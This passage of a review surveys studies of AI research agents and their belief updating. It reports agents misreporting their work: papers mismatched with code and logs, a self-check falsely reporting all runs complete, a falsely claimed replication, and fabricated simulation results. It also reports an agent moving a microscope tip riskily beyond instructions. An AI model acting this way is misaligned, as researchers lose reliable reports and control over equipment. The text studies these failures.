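Long projects give an agent many chances to catch its own mistakes. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) collected 15 open research problems from scientists, mostly at US national laboratories. The problems followed on from the scientists' own papers, and the scientists also set the conditions a good answer must meet. Nine agents each attempted all 15, working entirely in code and with no time limit. None of the 135 submissions met every condition, and 114 failed on integrity, most often because the submitted paper didn't match its code or its numbers didn't match the logs.

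The researchers read 64 of the runs to find out why. In 58 they found lenient self-checking, where an agent treated a limited check as proof that the whole task was done, or accepted a result despite evidence against it. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of functions at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check that everything had run, but based it on the same faulty schedule, so the program reported 41 of 41 runs complete even though four planned experiments were missing.

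In 34 of the 64 runs, agents recognised that they had missed a requirement and went ahead anyway. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that its method had missed its target and done worse than the existing method on three new materials, then wrote the paper around those results. Reporting the failure honestly was better than hiding it, but the agent did not go back to the method, which the scientist had asked it to improve.

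A submission failed the integrity test if it failed any one item. Newer models did much better on the test. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of 15 problems, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while the other six agents never passed. Astra was also the automated judge, so it graded its own submissions as well as the other agents'.

*FrontierPhysics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from different tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 46 of 168 attempts at physics research problems, and the human experts who labelled the attempts blamed lack of rigour, such as circular self-checking, more often than missing knowledge. The NMR agent made a related mistake when it falsely claimed a replication.

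### Agents on real instruments

All of these tests except part of Ríos-García and colleagues' ran on computers, and a real instrument gives a different kind of feedback. In *Evaluating large language model agents for automation of atomic force microscopy*, Mandal, Soni and colleagues (2025) gave agents 100 tasks built around a real atomic force microscope, which records the height of a surface by moving a fine tip on a flexible arm across it. The agents had three attempts at each task. GPT-4o failed 29% of attempts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 51.6%, Llama 3.3 60.6% and GPT-3.5 66.6%.

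Most of GPT-4o's failures came from faulty code. The software returned each error message to the agent and allowed up to 20 corrections, so in these cases GPT-4o failed to fix the code even when told that something was wrong. In another 5.7% of attempts, GPT-4o did not follow its instructions. When told only to change the arm that carries the tip, it also moved the tip in potentially risky ways. Mandal and colleagues call this "sleepwalking" and suggest that the agent may be acting from memory instead of following the request.

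Feedback worked better in the same laboratory when a genetic algorithm processed it. The agent used the algorithm to tune the microscope by keeping the best settings from each round and varying them. A formula scored how closely forward and backward scans of the same line agreed, with 1 for a perfect match. Scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.77 in the first round and exceeded 0.81 after 15 rounds of three images each.

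The study mostly measured whether agents can operate a microscope, and all four of its models are now old. More recent laboratory work includes some encouraging cases:

- *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (2026) describes an agent that reviewed 203 measurements of how thin films transmit light. The standard analysis had failed on 20. The agent repaired 16 by adjusting settings within fixed limits, and returned no value for the other four instead of forcing one.
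- In *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (2026), an agent mixing dye and water noticed that a result did not match its expectation and proposed a reason. A human operator found the actual cause. In a second experiment, the agent traced the problems itself.
- The microscope agent with the secretly bent tip eventually gave up instead of delivering bad images.

These are individual cases without error rates, and in each the surprise was about the equipment or the analysis. None tested whether an agent would give up a scientific explanation it favoured when a sound wet-lab result contradicted it. The Chalmers yeast system did move from glutamate to aminoadipate after a failed prediction, but that choice came from a statistical ranking.

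### Newer models and the arithmetic of belief

Much of the evidence that agents don't change their minds comes from GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind today's models. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the best reason to expect improvement. It tested models in worlds of fictional proteins. Each model was told the starting probability of every protein type and how likely each reading was under each type, and had to update its probabilities as readings came in. The paper compares the models' answers with exact calculations by Bayes' rule.

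Models that answered immediately did badly. When they could reason first, the best open model, Gemma 4 31B, performed as well as the exact calculation throughout. A harder version required numerical simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified this requirement, but when it could not run code, it reported made-up simulation results. Once it could run code, its answers were close to the correct probabilities.

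Current models can therefore revise beliefs correctly when someone asks for probabilities and supplies all the inputs. The fictional names also prevented remembered facts from competing with the data, much as the coded gene names did. A laboratory agent has to decide for itself whether a result bears on its hypothesis and estimate how likely that result would be if the hypothesis were false.

The newest models still make errors with real data. *NIBench* (2026) asked agents whether brain-imaging data supported a claim, contradicted it or left it undetermined. Claude Opus 5.5 was too certain in 18 judgments and too cautious in 11, while GPT-6 Astra was too certain in seven and too cautious in 22. Access to the data raised accuracy across three questions from 59.3% to 73.1% for Opus and from 40.7% to 73.1% for Astra, so both models did use the evidence. But the data did not always help. On a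 question about tau, a protein linked to Alzheimer's disease, access to the data lowered Opus's accuracy from 75.0% to 66.7%, while raising Astra's from 33.3% to 86.1%.

GPT-6 Astra also did well in the simulated heating experiments of *SciResearch-Eval*. *Agentic AI for Scientific Reasoning in Autonomous Quantum Sensing Experiments* (2026) found that successive models became much better at forming hypotheses from measurements on defects in diamond.

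### Making the agent write its beliefs down

If agents can update when asked, software could keep asking them. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, built a system on this idea, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol. The agent must enter each hypothesis in a register with a probability that it is true, and can change that probability only by attaching evidence and giving a reason. It can mark a hypothesis as supported only at 0.8 or above and as refuted only at 0.2 or below, and it must shelve any hypothesis it can't settle. Nobody can delete an entry, so a reader can follow each hypothesis from proposal to verdict.

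They tested it with GPT-5.5 on questions such as which crystal structure a computer model of atomic forces predicts for each compound in a family, and why. An ordinary planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on changing a belief. With the protocol, the agent went from evidence to a change of belief 78% of the time. Its confidence in one hypothesis about the arrangement of metals in a crystal fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and its confidence in a refined version then fell from 0.58 to 0.18, so it took the search in another direction.

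The contrast with the planning agent is partly an artifact of how belief change was measured. The protocol counted using the evidence tool to move a probability as a change of belief, and the planning agent had no such tool. It may have changed its mind without saying so. Each condition also had only three runs.

Takahara and Mizoguchi did not compare the accuracy of the two agents' conclusions. The agent with the protocol checked its final rules by predicting the structures of compounds it had not yet examined, but the planning agent's conclusions were not tested this way. The experiment therefore shows that the protocol made the reasoning easier to trace, but not whether it made the conclusions more accurate.

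No hypothesis in the register that started with a probability above 0.7 was overturned. The agent may have reserved high probabilities for good ideas, or it may have tested the ideas it favoured too leniently. Hypotheses formed by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for "supported". The agent also certified its own evidence as trustworthy, so a lenient agent could fill in the whole record correctly and still be wrong. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest adding automatic checks or an independent auditor.

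Other proposals make an agent's beliefs testable. *EvoSCM* (2026) has agents express a hypothesis as a causal model that a computer can run, so that it makes definite predictions. *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (2026) considers software that searches for surprising findings. If the software measures surprise against fixed beliefs, it keeps returning to questions it has already settled and counts the repeats as discoveries.

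### People cling to hypotheses too

In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule and let them test other triples to find it. The rule was any increasing sequence, but many people guessed something narrower, such as increasing even numbers, and kept testing triples that fitted their guess. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), those whose first answer was right had tried 1.79 triples that didn't fit their current guess for every one that did, compared with 0.24 for those whose first answer was wrong.

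Language models behave similarly in such games. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) found that the more a model tested examples that fitted its guess, the less likely it was to find the rule. Such tests can still help when the true rule is narrower than the guess, because an example may fit the guess but break the rule, which refutes the guess.

These games don't establish whether agents are less willing than working scientists to revise their beliefs. Ríos-García and colleagues compared agents with an ideal of scientific reasoning, and a chemist's notes might also contain unused evidence and untested claims. It is also sometimes reasonable to keep a theory despite a contradictory result, because, as Duhem's argument implies, a scientist who dropped a theory after every odd result would soon have no theories left.

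People have rivals who hold different beliefs, which gives them a protection that a single agent lacks. The physicists who doubted Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves did not have to persuade him, because they could build their own detectors and analyse their own data. Copies of one model, by contrast, are likely to resist the same results.
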